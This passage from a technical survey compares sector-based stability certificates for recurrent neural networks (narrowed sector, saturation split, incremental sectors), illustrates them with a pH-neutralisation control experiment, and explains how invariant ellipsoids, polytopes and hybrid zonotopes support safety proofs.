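For the saturation split, La Bella and colleagues prove a weaker result: if Ā is stable, the condition has a solution provided θ is small enough. But the activation function determines θ, which is always 0.2384 for tanh. For example, the network x⁺ = 1.9x − tanh(x) has Ā = 0.9 and converges to 0 from every |x| below 0.584, yet the split condition has no solution. Its inequalities allow ψ(v) = 0.2384v even for tiny v, which would make the state grow by almost 14 per cent at every step. The true remainder is far smaller near zero, but the global inequality for ψ doesn't reflect this.

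The value θ = 0.2384 is small enough for the split condition to be feasible exactly when the narrowed-sector condition is feasible with h ≈ 3.2 for every neuron. Deleting the second block row and column from the split condition and rescaling gives the narrowed-sector inequality with 1/(1 + h) = θ, or h ≈ 3.2. Conversely, a solution of the narrowed-sector condition for h ≈ 3.2 becomes a solution of the split condition if we set L = −CS, choose a small U and shrink the ellipsoid. The narrowed sector can therefore certify any network that the split can, although the two ellipsoids may differ in size.

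### Comparing the two on one neuron

The network x⁺ = (1 + a)x − tanh(x), with a between 0 and 1, is simple enough that both conditions can be solved by hand. Its linearisation is Ā = a. The state converges to 0 exactly when tanh(x)/x is greater than a at the starting point. The table gives the limit of the certified interval |x| < r in each case.

| a | Edge of the true basin | Narrowed sector | Saturation split |
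|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.915 | 1.915 | 1.354 |
| 0.7 | 1.184 | 1.184 | 1.066 |
| 0.9 | 0.584 | 0.584 | no solution |

The narrowed sector gives the whole basin because its lower line touches the graph of tanh at the point where the network stops converging. The split gives a smaller region, with r = 1/(a + θ), because it must assume the worst ratio for the dead zone and the worst ratio for the remainder at the same time. For a = 0.5, the dead zone is worst at the edge of the interval, v = 1.354, while the remainder is worst at v = 1. At the edge, tanh falls short of v by 35 per cent, but the proof allows for 50 per cent.

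With several states and neurons, the split has an advantage that it lacks with one neuron. The narrowed sector limits each pre-activation directly, so the ellipsoid must fit between the planes vᵢ = ±ȳ(hᵢ). The split instead limits the entries of Hx, and the solver can choose other directions for the rows of H. The solver also adjusts each row of H separately, whereas the search over h uses one value for all neurons. Which condition gives the larger ellipsoid therefore depends on the network.

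### Choosing a controller together with its certificate

So far the network has been fixed. In control, the network often models a plant, and the engineer chooses the feedback u = Kx. In the network equation with inputs, this replaces A with A + BK and C with C + EK, and the linearisation becomes

Ā = A + DC + (B + DE)K.

The matrix inequalities now contain products of the unknowns K and S. Introducing J = KS as a new unknown removes these products, since (C + EK)S = CS + EJ and ĀS = (A + DC)S + (B + DE)J. Solving for S and J then gives the controller K = JS⁻¹.

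A stable loop can still be slow or oscillate, so La Bella and colleagues add a performance measure, the H₂ norm. For a linear system, its square is the total energy of the output after a unit impulse at each disturbance input. They apply it to the loop's linearisation and choose the output to penalise the plant's output, the integrator's state and the control effort. The design then trades a low H₂ norm against a large ellipsoid. The resulting ellipsoid may not be the largest the controller allows, so they suggest fixing K and solving the analysis problem again for S alone.

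### The pH experiment

La Bella and colleagues tested both conditions on a standard simulated process in which an alkaline flow neutralises a chemical solution. The input is the flow rate and the output is the pH. They collected 30,000 samples, one every 25 seconds, while the flow rate jumped between levels in the range 14.35 to 16.35 mL/s. They trained an echo state network with three tanh states on 70 per cent of the data and validated it on the rest.

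The network reached a fit of 73 per cent on the validation data. Its typical error was therefore 27 per cent of the standard deviation of the measured pH, by D'Amico and colleagues' formula for this score. D'Amico and colleagues had obtained a fit of 84 per cent on the same process using an eight-state network with five linear states, though they used more data and a wider range of flow rates.

The controller combined feedback from the three network states with an integrator, so the loop had four states. As the theory predicts, the global condition had no solution, but both local conditions did. La Bella and colleagues then set the bound on the squared H₂ norm to values between 5 and 20 and compared the ellipsoids. Tightening the bound shrank the ellipsoid under both conditions, and at comparable performance the saturation split gave the larger ellipsoid.

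Each condition in this comparison produced its own controller, so the difference in size reflects both the gain K and the quality of the certificate. Separating the two effects would require fixing a single K and solving both analysis problems for it. The one-neuron table also shows that the split isn't always better.

With more than three network states, the design based on the split had numerical problems. The narrowed sector gave a solution for every size tested, up to 50 states. The paper writes the tested sizes as {3, 50}, which could mean the whole range from 3 to 50 or only those two sizes.

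| | Saturation split, 4 network states | Narrowed sector, 50 network states |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the main matrix | 18 | 152 |
| Unknowns in the certificate, with K fixed | 43 | 1,376 for each h |

La Bella and colleagues attribute the trouble to using two sector conditions together, which makes the problem computationally heavy. But a matrix with 18 rows is small for a modern solver, so size alone is an unlikely cause. More plausible causes are poor scaling or a problem that is close to infeasible because θ can't be reduced. The paper doesn't report enough detail to identify the cause. La Bella and colleagues recommend the split for a quick answer on a small network, since it takes one semidefinite program, and the narrowed sector for larger networks.

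La Bella and colleagues ran the controllers on the full process simulator with a target pH of 7. A lower H₂ norm gave a smoother response with less overshoot. The certificate is a proof about the three-state network only, so the evidence about the plant comes from these runs. They argue that the proof has some robustness because it holds for every activation function that satisfies the sector inequalities. This covers a change in φ but not errors in the trained weights, which are a more likely source of the mismatch between the network and the process.

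The real controller also has to estimate the network's hidden states, because they don't correspond to anything measurable in the plant. La Bella and colleagues use an observer, a copy of the model that is corrected using the measured output, and note that its error decays to zero. That would be enough for a global certificate, but with a local one, a large initial error could push the state out of the ellipsoid before the error has decayed. A complete proof therefore needs a bound on the error that holds from the start.

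### Nonzero equilibria and persistent inputs

Both theorems concern an equilibrium at the origin, where every pre-activation is zero. Shifting the coordinates doesn't make them apply to other equilibria. At the positive equilibrium of the one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x), the pre-activation is 1.915 and the slope of tanh is 0.083, but the theorems assume a slope of 1 at the equilibrium and no steeper slope anywhere else. Rescaling the function to have slope 1 there would raise its slope at v = 0 to about 12. The sectors must be derived again around each equilibrium, as Steil did in 2000. *Associative Memory System via Threshold Linear Networks* (2026) does this for networks with ReLU-type neurons that store patterns as attractors. After training, it solves a semidefinite program at each attractor to find a local ellipsoid around it and a bound on the noise the stored pattern tolerates.

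The same limit affects the integrator loop. A constant nonzero reference moves the equilibrium away from the origin, so the ellipsoid computed for a zero reference no longer applies without modification. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) instead describes the network by the changes in its state from one step to the next, which are zero at any constant operating point. Its sector inequality compares two pre-activations and has an adjustable parameter for each neuron that serves the same purpose as h.

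Neither theorem covers persistent inputs, such as measurement noise or a varying disturbance. Because V strictly decreases, an ellipsoid can stay invariant under small inputs, but the largest ellipsoid often allows only the smallest ones. For example, the neuron x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x) + u, with input u, has the invariant interval |x| ≤ 0.88 for every |u| up to 0.266. The interval |x| ≤ 1.9 covers almost the whole basin but stays invariant only for inputs up to about 0.006. The computation of an ellipsoid for a network with inputs therefore has to include their size from the start. Ravasio and colleagues do this for the same pH process.

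## 2025 and 2026: ellipsoids that hold under bounded disturbances

Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues included the size of the disturbance in the matrix inequalities, so that their ellipsoids stay invariant under persistent inputs. They also dropped the assumption that the controller can read the hidden state. Their controller estimates the state from a noisy output and steers the network to a setpoint that need not be the origin. The proof uses two invariant ellipsoids, one for the estimation error and one for the estimated state's deviation from the setpoint.

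### A sector bound for differences

La Bella and colleagues compare each pre-activation with zero. An estimation error is the difference between two moving states, so Ravasio and colleagues need an inequality for any two pre-activations v₁ and v₂. Let Δv be their difference and Δq the difference between q(v₁) and q(v₂), where q(v) = v − φ(v) is again the shortfall of the activation function. The incremental sector condition is

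Δq·(Δv − hΔq) ≥ 0 whenever |v₁| and |v₂| are both at most v̄(h).

The condition means that q rises between the two points at an average rate between 0 and 1/h, so φ rises at an average rate between 1 − 1/h and 1. With h = 1, the condition holds for all pairs of points. A larger h raises the lower bound on φ's rate, which makes the matrix inequality easier to satisfy, but the condition then holds only on a bounded interval.

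The limit v̄(h) is the point where the slope of q reaches 1/h. Ravasio and colleagues compute it numerically, but for tanh the slope of q is tanh²(v), so v̄(h) = artanh(1/√h).

| h | Lower slope | Limit for comparing any two points | Limit for comparing with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 1.146 | 2.985 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 1.915 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.658 | 1.288 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0.311 | 0.553 |

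The last column gives the limits from the narrowed sector of La Bella and colleagues at the same lower slopes. Comparing any two points, rather than each point with zero, shrinks the interval by about half or more, because the slope of tanh must then exceed the lower slope everywhere in the interval. A comparison with zero involves only the average slope between zero and the other point.

### The ellipsoid and its size

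Suppose the network has an equilibrium x̄ under the constant input ū, and the actual input is ū + w, where w can be any vector in an ellipsoid E(W). Write e = x − x̄ for the deviation of the state and p for the deviation of q from its equilibrium value. With Ā = A + DC and B̄ = B + DE, the deviations follow

e⁺ = Āe + B̄w − Dp,  Δv = Ce + Ew.

Neither equation contains x̄ or ū. Let V(e) = eᵀPe for a positive definite matrix P. The first requirement is that

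V(e⁺) − V(e) ≤ −eᵀRe + wᵀW⁻¹w

for some positive definite R. The term eᵀRe is the decrease that the network must achieve without a disturbance, and the last term, which is at most 1, is the increase that a disturbance may cause.

The S-procedure adds the incremental sector condition with one multiplier per neuron. Taking the Schur complement and setting Q = P⁻¹ and N = QRQ then turns the requirement into the main matrix inequality, that

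```
( Q − N   −QCᵀ     0     QĀᵀ  )
(  −CQ     2hU    −E    −UDᵀ  )
(   0      −Eᵀ    W⁻¹    B̄ᵀ   )
(   ĀQ    −DU      B̄      Q   )
```

be positive semidefinite. Here h is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' values, and the diagonal matrix U contains the inverses of the multipliers. For fixed h, every block is linear in the unknowns Q, N and U.

The second condition, N ⪰ Q/γ for a positive number γ, fixes the size of the ellipsoid. It is equivalent to R ⪰ P/γ, so the decrease is at least V(e)/γ. Therefore

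V(e⁺) ≤ (1 − 1/γ)V(e) + 1.

Dividing this by γ gives the α-weighted certificate for bounded inputs with α = 1/γ, so the region where V(e) ≤ γ is invariant. Ravasio and colleagues write E(P) for the set where eᵀPe ≤ 1, so they call this region E(P/γ). In the convention that uses the inverse matrix, the region is E(S) with S = γQ, shifted so that its center is x̄.

A smaller N makes the main inequality easier to satisfy, so if the only aim is invariance, N can be set to Q/γ without loss of generality. The method still requires a search over one number, as the global method does.

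Working with deviations also gives tighter bounds when there is a constant bias, even with h = 1. For example, the system x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.2 + w) with |w| ≤ 0.1 has an equilibrium at 0.365 when there is no disturbance. The deviation e from this equilibrium satisfies |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + 0.1, so the interval from 0.165 to 0.565 is invariant. With a certificate centred at zero, the bias counts as part of an input of size up to 0.3, and the resulting interval is from −0.6 to 0.6.

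### Sharing the room in each interval

For h above 1, the proof must also keep each pre-activation between −v̄ᵢ(hᵢ) and v̄ᵢ(hᵢ). At the setpoint, neuron i has the pre-activation vᵢ* = Cᵢx̄ + Eᵢū. The nearer end of the interval is at a distance of

rᵢ = v̄ᵢ(hᵢ) − |vᵢ*|,

and this is all the room that deviations may use. The subtraction makes the certificate local to the setpoint. If rᵢ is negative, the equilibrium itself lies outside the interval and the proof cannot start.

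The state and the disturbance share this room. Over the ellipsoid E(S), the state's deviation can shift the pre-activation by at most a = √(CᵢSCᵢᵀ), and the disturbance can shift it by at most b = √(EᵢWEᵢᵀ). The exact requirement is a + b ≤ rᵢ. Ravasio and colleagues use the stronger condition

2a² + 2b² ≤ rᵢ²,

which they write as the requirement that the matrix

```
( S⁻¹/2      0      Cᵢᵀ )
(   0      W⁻¹/2    Eᵢᵀ )
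(   Cᵢ       Eᵢ     rᵢ² )
```

be positive semidefinite. Multiplying the first block row and column by Q makes it linear in Q for fixed γ. The condition is sufficient because (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b².

The two requirements coincide when a and b are equal, but the matrix inequality is much stricter when the disturbance is small. If b is a tenth of rᵢ, the exact requirement allows the state 90 per cent of rᵢ, while the matrix inequality allows only 70 per cent. For a fixed disturbance set, b is a constant, so CᵢSCᵢᵀ ≤ (rᵢ − b)² would be exact and still linear in S.

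With an estimated state, the network's pre-activation deviates because of three effects, which are the estimated state's distance from the setpoint, the estimation error and the disturbance. In the observer's copy of the network, measurement noise replaces the disturbance. The condition on the three effects, a, b and c, is 3a² + 3b² + 3c² ≤ rᵢ², so the estimated state can use at most 58 per cent of the room even if the other two effects are tiny.

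### The trade-off in one neuron

The network x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x) + u shows how h, the setpoint and the disturbance interact. Its pre-activation is x itself, and Ā = 0.5. The incremental sector gives

|e⁺| ≤ (0.5 + 1/h)|e| + |w|,

so an interval of half-width r around the setpoint is invariant for disturbances up to (0.5 − 1/h)·r. This requires h > 2. The disturbance doesn't enter the pre-activation directly, so r can be as large as v̄(h) − |x̄| if the proof uses the exact containment requirement.

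For the setpoint 0, the certified disturbance is 0.075 at h = 2.5, 0.145 at h = 5.5 and 0.102 at h = 20. It is largest at the middle value because a small h gives a long interval with little proven contraction, while a large h gives strong proven contraction on an interval too short to absorb much disturbance. The next table uses the best h for each setpoint and compares the certified disturbance with the true limit, above which some disturbance sequence makes the state diverge.

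| Setpoint x̄ | Half-width of the certified interval | Largest certified disturbance | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| 0.4 | 0.238 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 0.139 | 0.015 | 0.029 |

The certificate proves about half of the true tolerance in each row because it uses the steepest slope of q anywhere in the interval. For the setpoint 0, a sector that compares only with zero would prove the full 0.266. Splitting the room evenly would reduce the incremental result further, from 0.145 to 0.102.

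### What this offers a network with several equilibria

The neuron in the table has three equilibria under zero input, at 0 and ±1.915, so global convergence can't be proved. The local certificate still works at 0 and, with suitable constant inputs, at every setpoint of magnitude up to 0.881. Beyond that, the equilibria are unstable. The main inequality doesn't contain the setpoint, so one choice of Q, U and h can serve several setpoints, provided each leaves enough room.

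The one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x + u), by contrast, has its two useful equilibria at pre-activations of ±1.915. Any interval symmetric around zero that contains either value also contains 0. As with the earlier sectors around zero, the proof would then have to cover the unstable linear system with Ā = 2. Raising h doesn't help, because it changes only the lower slope.

The main inequality implies that any two states whose pre-activations lie in the intervals approach each other under the same input, so this region contains at most one equilibrium for that input. The method suits networks that saturation makes unstable, such as a model of an unstable plant with a limited actuator, but not networks whose stable states depend on saturation, as in many memory networks.

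The mismatch is clearest at strongly saturated equilibria. In the network that Steil trained, 19 neurons had equilibrium values beyond ±4.7. A symmetric interval that reaches 4.7 requires an h below about 1.0004, which gives practically the global sector, with slopes from 0 to 1. Yet the slope of tanh never exceeds 0.0025 between 3.7 and 5.7. Centring the interval on the equilibrium's pre-activation would make use of this smaller bound.

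Such a shifted interval makes a proof possible for the one-bit memory. The incremental argument then certifies inputs up to 0.299, the same limit as the older bound of Bengio and colleagues. Shifting the interval changes only the two slopes and the room available to each neuron, so the rest of the derivation stays the same.

### Estimating the state as well

Ravasio and colleagues also bound the observer's error from the start, which the proof of La Bella and colleagues did not do. The new observer feeds the difference between the measured and predicted outputs into both the state and the pre-activations, with a separate correction gain for each.

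The true state and its estimate follow nearly the same equation, so their difference, the estimation error, follows an equation of the same form as the deviation from a setpoint. The disturbance in this equation consists of the process disturbance and the measurement noise. The same kind of matrix inequality gives an ellipsoid that the error cannot leave if it starts inside and both sets of pre-activations stay in their intervals.

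The controller applies u = ū + K(x̂ − x̄), where x̂ is the estimate. Measurement noise and estimation error together act as a bounded disturbance on the estimated state, which leads to the second ellipsoid. The true state equals the estimate plus the error, so it stays within the Minkowski sum of the two ellipsoids around the setpoint.

Ravasio and colleagues prove exactly when the main inequalities have solutions. The observer's inequality has a solution for some h if and only if the linearised network is detectable, meaning that every mode that doesn't decay affects the measured output. A correction gain can then stabilise the linearised error. For the controller, the condition is stabilisability, meaning that the input can influence every mode that doesn't decay. The researchers prove both results by raising h until its block in the matrix dominates the others, as La Bella and colleagues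 do in their feasibility proof.

These results don't guarantee that an invariant ellipsoid exists. A persistent disturbance sets a minimum size for the ellipsoid, while raising h shortens the intervals it must fit inside. In the one-neuron example at setpoint 0, no h gives a certificate for disturbances of size 0.2, although the true limit is 0.266. Ravasio and colleagues warn that a chosen setpoint may have no solution if the disturbances are too large.

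The procedure designs the observer first. It starts with h = 1 and γ = 1, raises γ in small steps, and increases h only if every γ up to a chosen maximum fails. This order tries the least restrictive sector first. The observer conditions contain products of unknowns, so the procedure solves a reduced problem, fixes the sector multipliers it finds, and then solves the full set of LMIs. It then runs the same search for the controller, with the observer's error ellipsoid as a known disturbance set. The search raises h by the same amount for all neurons, even if only one neuron needs the increase.

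### The pH process with predictive control

The fixed gain K works only if the initial estimate lies in the ellipsoid around the setpoint, and that ellipsoid may be small. Ravasio and colleagues therefore combine K with model predictive control. At each step, this method plans N future inputs for an undisturbed copy of the network and applies the first one with a correction. The correction uses K to keep the estimated state within the invariant ellipsoid around the planned state.

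The ellipsoid now moves along the planned path. The planner tightens the limits on inputs and outputs by the width of the ellipsoids and keeps enough room in every neuron's interval. The plan must also end in another invariant ellipsoid around the setpoint. A small moving ellipsoid is better because a wider one leaves the planner tighter limits, whereas the fixed controller benefits from a large ellipsoid that contains more initial states. If a plan exists at the first step and the initial estimation error is within its ellipsoid, a plan provably exists at every later step. The output converges to a neighbourhood of the setpoint whose size depends on the two ellipsoids.

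The test case was the simulated pH-neutralisation process that La Bella and colleagues had used. The model had eight states and eight tanh neurons and made one prediction every 15 seconds. The alkaline flow could vary between 11.2 and 17.2, and the pH had to stay between 5.94 and 9.13. Ravasio and colleagues rescaled both ranges to run from 0 to 1 and added measurement noise of at most 0.01 to the rescaled output, which is about 0.03 pH units.

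They used the same gain K in both controllers, so the comparison isolates the effect of planning. For each target pH, they determined the steady starting values from which the controller could reach the target without violating a limit. Planning three steps ahead gave a larger range of starting values than the fixed controller, and planning ten steps (150 seconds) ahead enlarged it considerably further. Computing each control step took 0.34 seconds on average, about 2 per cent of the time between samples.

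In a simulation with a changing target and a ten-step plan, the input and output stayed within their limits and within the bounds computed from the ellipsoids. The simulation used a physical model of the process rather than the trained network, so it also tested the effect of modelling errors. The certificate covers these errors only if they stay within the assumed bound on the disturbance.

### Constant disturbances, neighbouring networks and other shapes

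*Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* handles constant disturbances by tracking the current output error and the changes in the network's state. Subtracting consecutive steps removes any constant disturbance from the state equation. The controller also doesn't need the setpoint's hidden state or input, which an imperfect model may predict wrongly. The method covers multi-layer networks and yields a local invariant ellipsoid in the new variables. However, a disturbance that keeps varying doesn't cancel, and the sector condition again uses intervals symmetric around zero.

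The disturbance can also come from other networks. Ravasio, Farina and Ballarino (2026), in *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models*, divide a large plant into recurrent subsystems that affect each other through their inputs. Each local controller is given the inputs its neighbours use at their setpoints, but not their current inputs, and treats the difference as a disturbance. The neighbours' input limits are ellipsoids, so the disturbance lies in the Minkowski sum of those ellipsoids, each multiplied by its coupling matrix.

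Each subsystem then needs an invariant set for the deviation between its actual and planned states. This replaces one large planning problem with several small ones, but the bound assumes that all of a subsystem's neighbours can disturb it in the worst direction at once. If the coupling is strong, the tightened limits can leave no feasible plan. The proof also requires the combined system to be stable when all the local gains are applied together. Because the proof uses global incremental stability without local sectors, it doesn't apply to subsystems that still have several equilibria under the same input after feedback.

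Learned functions offer more flexible shapes than ellipsoids. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, consider any system with a continuous update rule and a bounded, closed set of disturbances. They start from an invariant set that attracts nearby states and look for all initial states from which every trajectory remains safe and converges to that set. For the one-bit memory with inputs up to 0.1, the invariant set could be the interval from 0.946 to 0.966, and the initial states to find are those above about 0.100.

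Serry and colleagues argue that methods with a fixed form of Lyapunov function, such as a quadratic one, often give regions that are too small, especially when the safe set has a complicated shape. They characterise the desired region with a function defined on sets of states and train a neural network to approximate it. A formal verifier then checks the resulting region, because a small training error does not guarantee that the region is valid. The region does not have to be symmetric like an ellipsoid, but the verifier has to cover the state space piece by piece, which takes far more computation than testing whether a few matrices are positive semidefinite. The two approaches can be combined by using a semidefinite program to find a small attracting ellipsoid as the starting set.

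## Using an ellipsoid as an inductive invariant in a safety proof

An invariant ellipsoid proves that a network is safe only if the network starts inside it and no unsafe state lies inside it. A safety proof for unlimited time therefore consists of three checks on the same matrix S, with the same bound on the inputs:

1. The initial state x₀ lies in E(S), so x₀ᵀS⁻¹x₀ ≤ 1.
2. Every step maps E(S) into itself for every allowed input.
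3. E(S) contains no unsafe state.

By induction, every later state is then in E(S) and therefore safe. A solution to the semidefinite programs in the earlier sections proves that E(S) is invariant, provided that it satisfies the matrix inequality exactly and not just to within the solver's rounding error.

### Checking for unsafe states

Hidden states generally have no physical meaning, as Bonassi and colleagues note, so a safety requirement usually limits an output instead, such as a temperature y = cᵀx that must stay below d. The unsafe states are then those with cᵀx ≥ d.

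Recall that the largest output over E(S) is √(cᵀSc). To derive this, write x = S^½z, where S^½ is the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is S. Then xᵀS⁻¹x = zᵀz, so x lies in E(S) exactly when ‖z‖ ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

cᵀx = (S^½c)ᵀz ≤ ‖S^½c‖ = √(cᵀSc).

The state x = Sc/√(cᵀSc) reaches this bound, so E(S) contains no unsafe states exactly when √(cᵀSc) < d. For an ellipsoid centred at x̄, the condition is cᵀx̄ + √(cᵀSc) < d. If the output also contains a direct term gᵀu with ‖u‖ ≤ ū, the left side grows by ū‖g‖.

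For an ellipsoid centred at the origin and a fixed α, all three checks are linear matrix inequalities in S. The Schur complement turns the condition on the initial state into one, and cᵀSc is linear in S. A single semidefinite program can therefore search for an ellipsoid that passes all three. If it finds none, the network may still be safe, because every invariant ellipsoid can contain states the network never reaches.

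Program analysts used ellipsoids as loop invariants well before the recent work on recurrent networks. In 2004 Jérôme Feret published an analysis of programs with digital filters. A second-order filter computes each output from its two previous outputs and the latest inputs. Its internal values often spiral as they decay, so an ellipse is inductive even when no choice of separate intervals for the variables is. In 2012 Pierre Roux and colleagues extended the idea to linear controllers of any order. They used methods from control theory to find the ellipsoids and accounted for floating-point rounding.

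### A network that rotates its state

The network

x⁺ = tanh(0.9Rx + u),  ‖u‖ ≤ 0.02,

has two neurons, and R rotates the state by 45 degrees. It is the spiralling network from the comparison of boxes and ellipsoids, with an input added. Suppose that it starts at 0 and that x₁ + x₂ must stay below 0.3.

This requirement isn't inductive. The state (1, −1) satisfies it, but without input the next state is about (0.855, 0), which doesn't.

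The missing invariant is the disc of radius 0.2, which is E(S) with S = 0.04·I and contains the initial state. The rotation preserves lengths, so from any state in the disc the pre-activation has length at most 0.9·0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. Tanh only moves each coordinate closer to zero, so the next state is also in the disc. With c = (1, 1), the largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the disc is √0.08 ≈ 0.283, which completes the proof. Inputs that push the state outwards at every step can bring the sum to about 0.26, so the bound is less than 9 per cent too high.

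The smallest box around the disc allows a sum of 0.4. It isn't invariant either, because even without input its corner (0.2, 0.2) moves to about (0, 0.249). A centred square becomes invariant only at a half-width of about 0.75, where it allows a sum of 1.5.

Sometimes a state is unsafe only if several inequalities hold at once. Suppose the unsafe states are those where both neurons are at least 0.15. The disc contains states with x₁ ≥ 0.15 and states with x₂ ≥ 0.15, so neither inequality alone proves that the disc misses the unsafe region. Adding them gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.3, which no state in the disc satisfies. In general, one looks for nonnegative weights such that no state in the ellipsoid satisfies the weighted sum of the inequalities. Such weights always exist if the unsafe region is a nonempty polytope that the ellipsoid misses, and finding them is a convex problem.

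### Passing the ellipsoid to a linear solver

The hidden state often feeds further layers without memory, as in the speaker-recognition networks used to test RnnVerify. A verification tool can analyse those layers given the set of hidden states that can reach them, but many such tools accept only linear constraints.

The formula for the largest output provides suitable ones. For any direction a, every state in E(S) satisfies

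aᵀx ≤ √(aᵀSa).

This inequality describes a half-space whose boundary touches the ellipsoid E(S). Any number of these half-spaces intersect in a polytope that contains E(S), and the solver may assume that the hidden state lies in this polytope at every step. If the solver finds no unsafe output under this assumption, the network is safe.

We don't have to fix the directions in advance. If the solver returns an unsafe state x outside the ellipsoid, we can add the half-space with a = S⁻¹x. This excludes x, because aᵀx equals xᵀS⁻¹x, which is above 1, while the bound √(aᵀSa) is the square root of that number and therefore smaller. In the rotating network, a solver given only the four sides of the box may return the corner (0.2, 0.2). The new constraint is then 5x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ √2, or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.283, which is the bound we need for the proof. If the solver instead returns an unsafe state inside the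 ellipsoid, no tangent half-space can exclude it, and we need a different ellipsoid.

The half-spaces are valid because the ellipsoid is invariant, but the polytope they form may not be inductive. For example, a solver can't prove that the box around the disc is inductive, even though the box contains every reachable state. Adding the four diagonal half-planes |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 0.283 and |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.283 turns the box into a regular octagon, which is inductive because a 45-degree rotation maps its faces onto each other. If the rotation were 22.5 degrees, the disc would still be inductive but the octagon wouldn't.

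A polytope drawn around a slightly larger ellipsoid can be inductive. For example, 32 evenly spaced tangents to the disc of radius 0.212 form a polygon whose corners are 0.2130 from the origin. From any state in this polygon, the next state is at most 0.9·0.2130 + 0.02 ≈ 0.2117 from the origin, which is inside the disc and therefore inside the polygon. The polygon is inductive for every rotation angle and, if one face is perpendicular to the diagonal, still proves that the sum stays below 0.3. In higher dimensions, such a close fit takes far more faces. The corners of a box around a 100-dimensional ball, for example, are ten times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

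When the solver has to prove that states lie inside the ellipsoid, it can use an inner box aligned with the ellipsoid's axes, whose half-widths are the ellipsoid's semi-axes divided by √n. Showing that the states lie in an outer polytope is not enough, because that polytope also contains points outside the ellipsoid. The inner box has only 2n faces, and all its corners are on the ellipsoid. For the disc of radius 0.2, its half-width is about 0.141.

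### Starting outside the invariant set

Recurrent networks usually start from the hidden state zero, which lies outside an invariant ellipsoid around a nonzero equilibrium x̄ when x̄ᵀS⁻¹x̄ > 1. In that case, the proof must first show that every allowed input sequence brings the state into the ellipsoid within N steps, and that every state before entry is safe.

The interval from 0.165 to 0.565, around the equilibrium, is invariant for the neuron x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.2 + w) with |w| ≤ 0.1.

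| Step | Lowest possible state | Highest possible state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.469 |

After three steps the state is certain to be in the interval, and it stays there because the interval is invariant. Simulating one input sequence wouldn't prove this, because another sequence might keep the state outside for longer.

Here a wider interval that includes 0 is also invariant, so the proof could skip its first part. This may not be possible for a network with several equilibria. The one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) becomes negative if it starts at 0 and receives u = −0.1, so no invariant set of nonnegative states can contain 0 if such inputs are allowed. Suppose instead that the first input is a pulse of at least 0.4 that writes the bit, and that later inputs have size at most 0.1. The state is then at least 0.380 after the pulse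 and at least 0.578 one step later, which puts it in the invariant interval from 0.5 to 1. The two parts of this proof use different input limits, and the proof applies only if the pulse arrives.

Some stability results guarantee that the state enters the ellipsoid without such a calculation. Bonassi and colleagues explain that under incremental input-to-state stability, the effect of the initial state fades, so the inputs alone eventually determine the state. A trajectory from any starting point then approaches one that starts in the ellipsoid under the same inputs. Bounding the number of steps requires a convergence rate. If the α-weighted certificate holds outside the ellipsoid with α = 0.1, a state with V = 4 will have V ≤ 1.1 after 33 steps, and the region V ≤ 1.1 is also invariant. A network with several equilibria is not incrementally input-to-state stable, so it usually needs the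 finite calculation.

### Exact sets for a few steps

For ReLU networks, the finite part of a proof can be exact. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* describes reachable sets as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope contains every point

c + Gξ + Hβ,

where the entries of ξ lie between −1 and 1, the entries of β are either −1 or 1, and both satisfy a list of linear equations. Each choice of β selects one polytope (or none), so k binary entries can describe up to 2ᵏ polytopes at once.

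In the paper, one recurrent network models a plant and another controls it. All hidden states start at zero, and there is no external input. A ReLU whose pre-activation can have either sign adds one binary entry, four continuous entries and three equations; other ReLUs add none. At each layer, the method combines the hidden state from the previous step with the new signal from the layer below. The sets representing the hidden state and the signal share their coefficients, so the method combines only values that come from the same initial plant state.

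The test case has two carts with springs and dampers. The four-dimensional state is the position and velocity of each cart, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The plant network has four memory units and the controller has eight. The number of ReLUs with an undecided sign is 3 at step 2, 5 at step 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5, so the exact set at step 5 may combine up to 512 polytopes.

One can save computation by limiting the number of binary entries. The method then ranks the undecided ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would enclose each one's graph. It keeps the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact and replaces the others with their triangles. The resulting set still contains every reachable state, but it is larger. In the cart example, a limit of two binary entries gave visibly larger sets than the exact calculation.

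If an exact reachable set overlaps the unsafe region, this proves that a failure occurs, whereas the unsafe states in an overlapping ellipsoid may be unreachable. The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region. For the carts, it found all starting states in the initial box from which the system reaches a small unsafe region at step 5, and the states the system passes through on the way.

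The calculation covers only 0.4 seconds of motion, and each further step can add binary entries. A solver could extend the proof to unlimited time by checking that the final hybrid zonotope lies in the inner box of an invariant ellipsoid. Both sets would have to describe the hidden states of the two networks together.

### Polynomial sets

Detailleur and colleagues still prove safety for unlimited time, but they replace the ellipsoid with a set q(x) ≥ 0, where q can be a polynomial of higher degree. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, their method searches for a way to write it as a sum of squares. This search is a semidefinite program because every sum of squares has the form mᵀQm, with Q positive semidefinite and m a list of products of the variables. To prove invariance, the method shows that q(x⁺) is nonnegative whenever q(x) is, using an extended S-procedure in which polynomials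 replace the constant multipliers.

The extra flexibility can matter for networks that store several bits. For separate copies of the one-bit memory with inputs up to 0.5, an argument in an earlier section ruled out axis-aligned ellipsoids for six or more neurons. The same argument rules out sets of the form Σeᵢ⁴ ≤ r⁴, where eᵢ is the deviation of neuron i from its equilibrium, only for 33 or more neurons. These sets have flatter sides and fuller corners than ellipsoids, so they are closer to a box.

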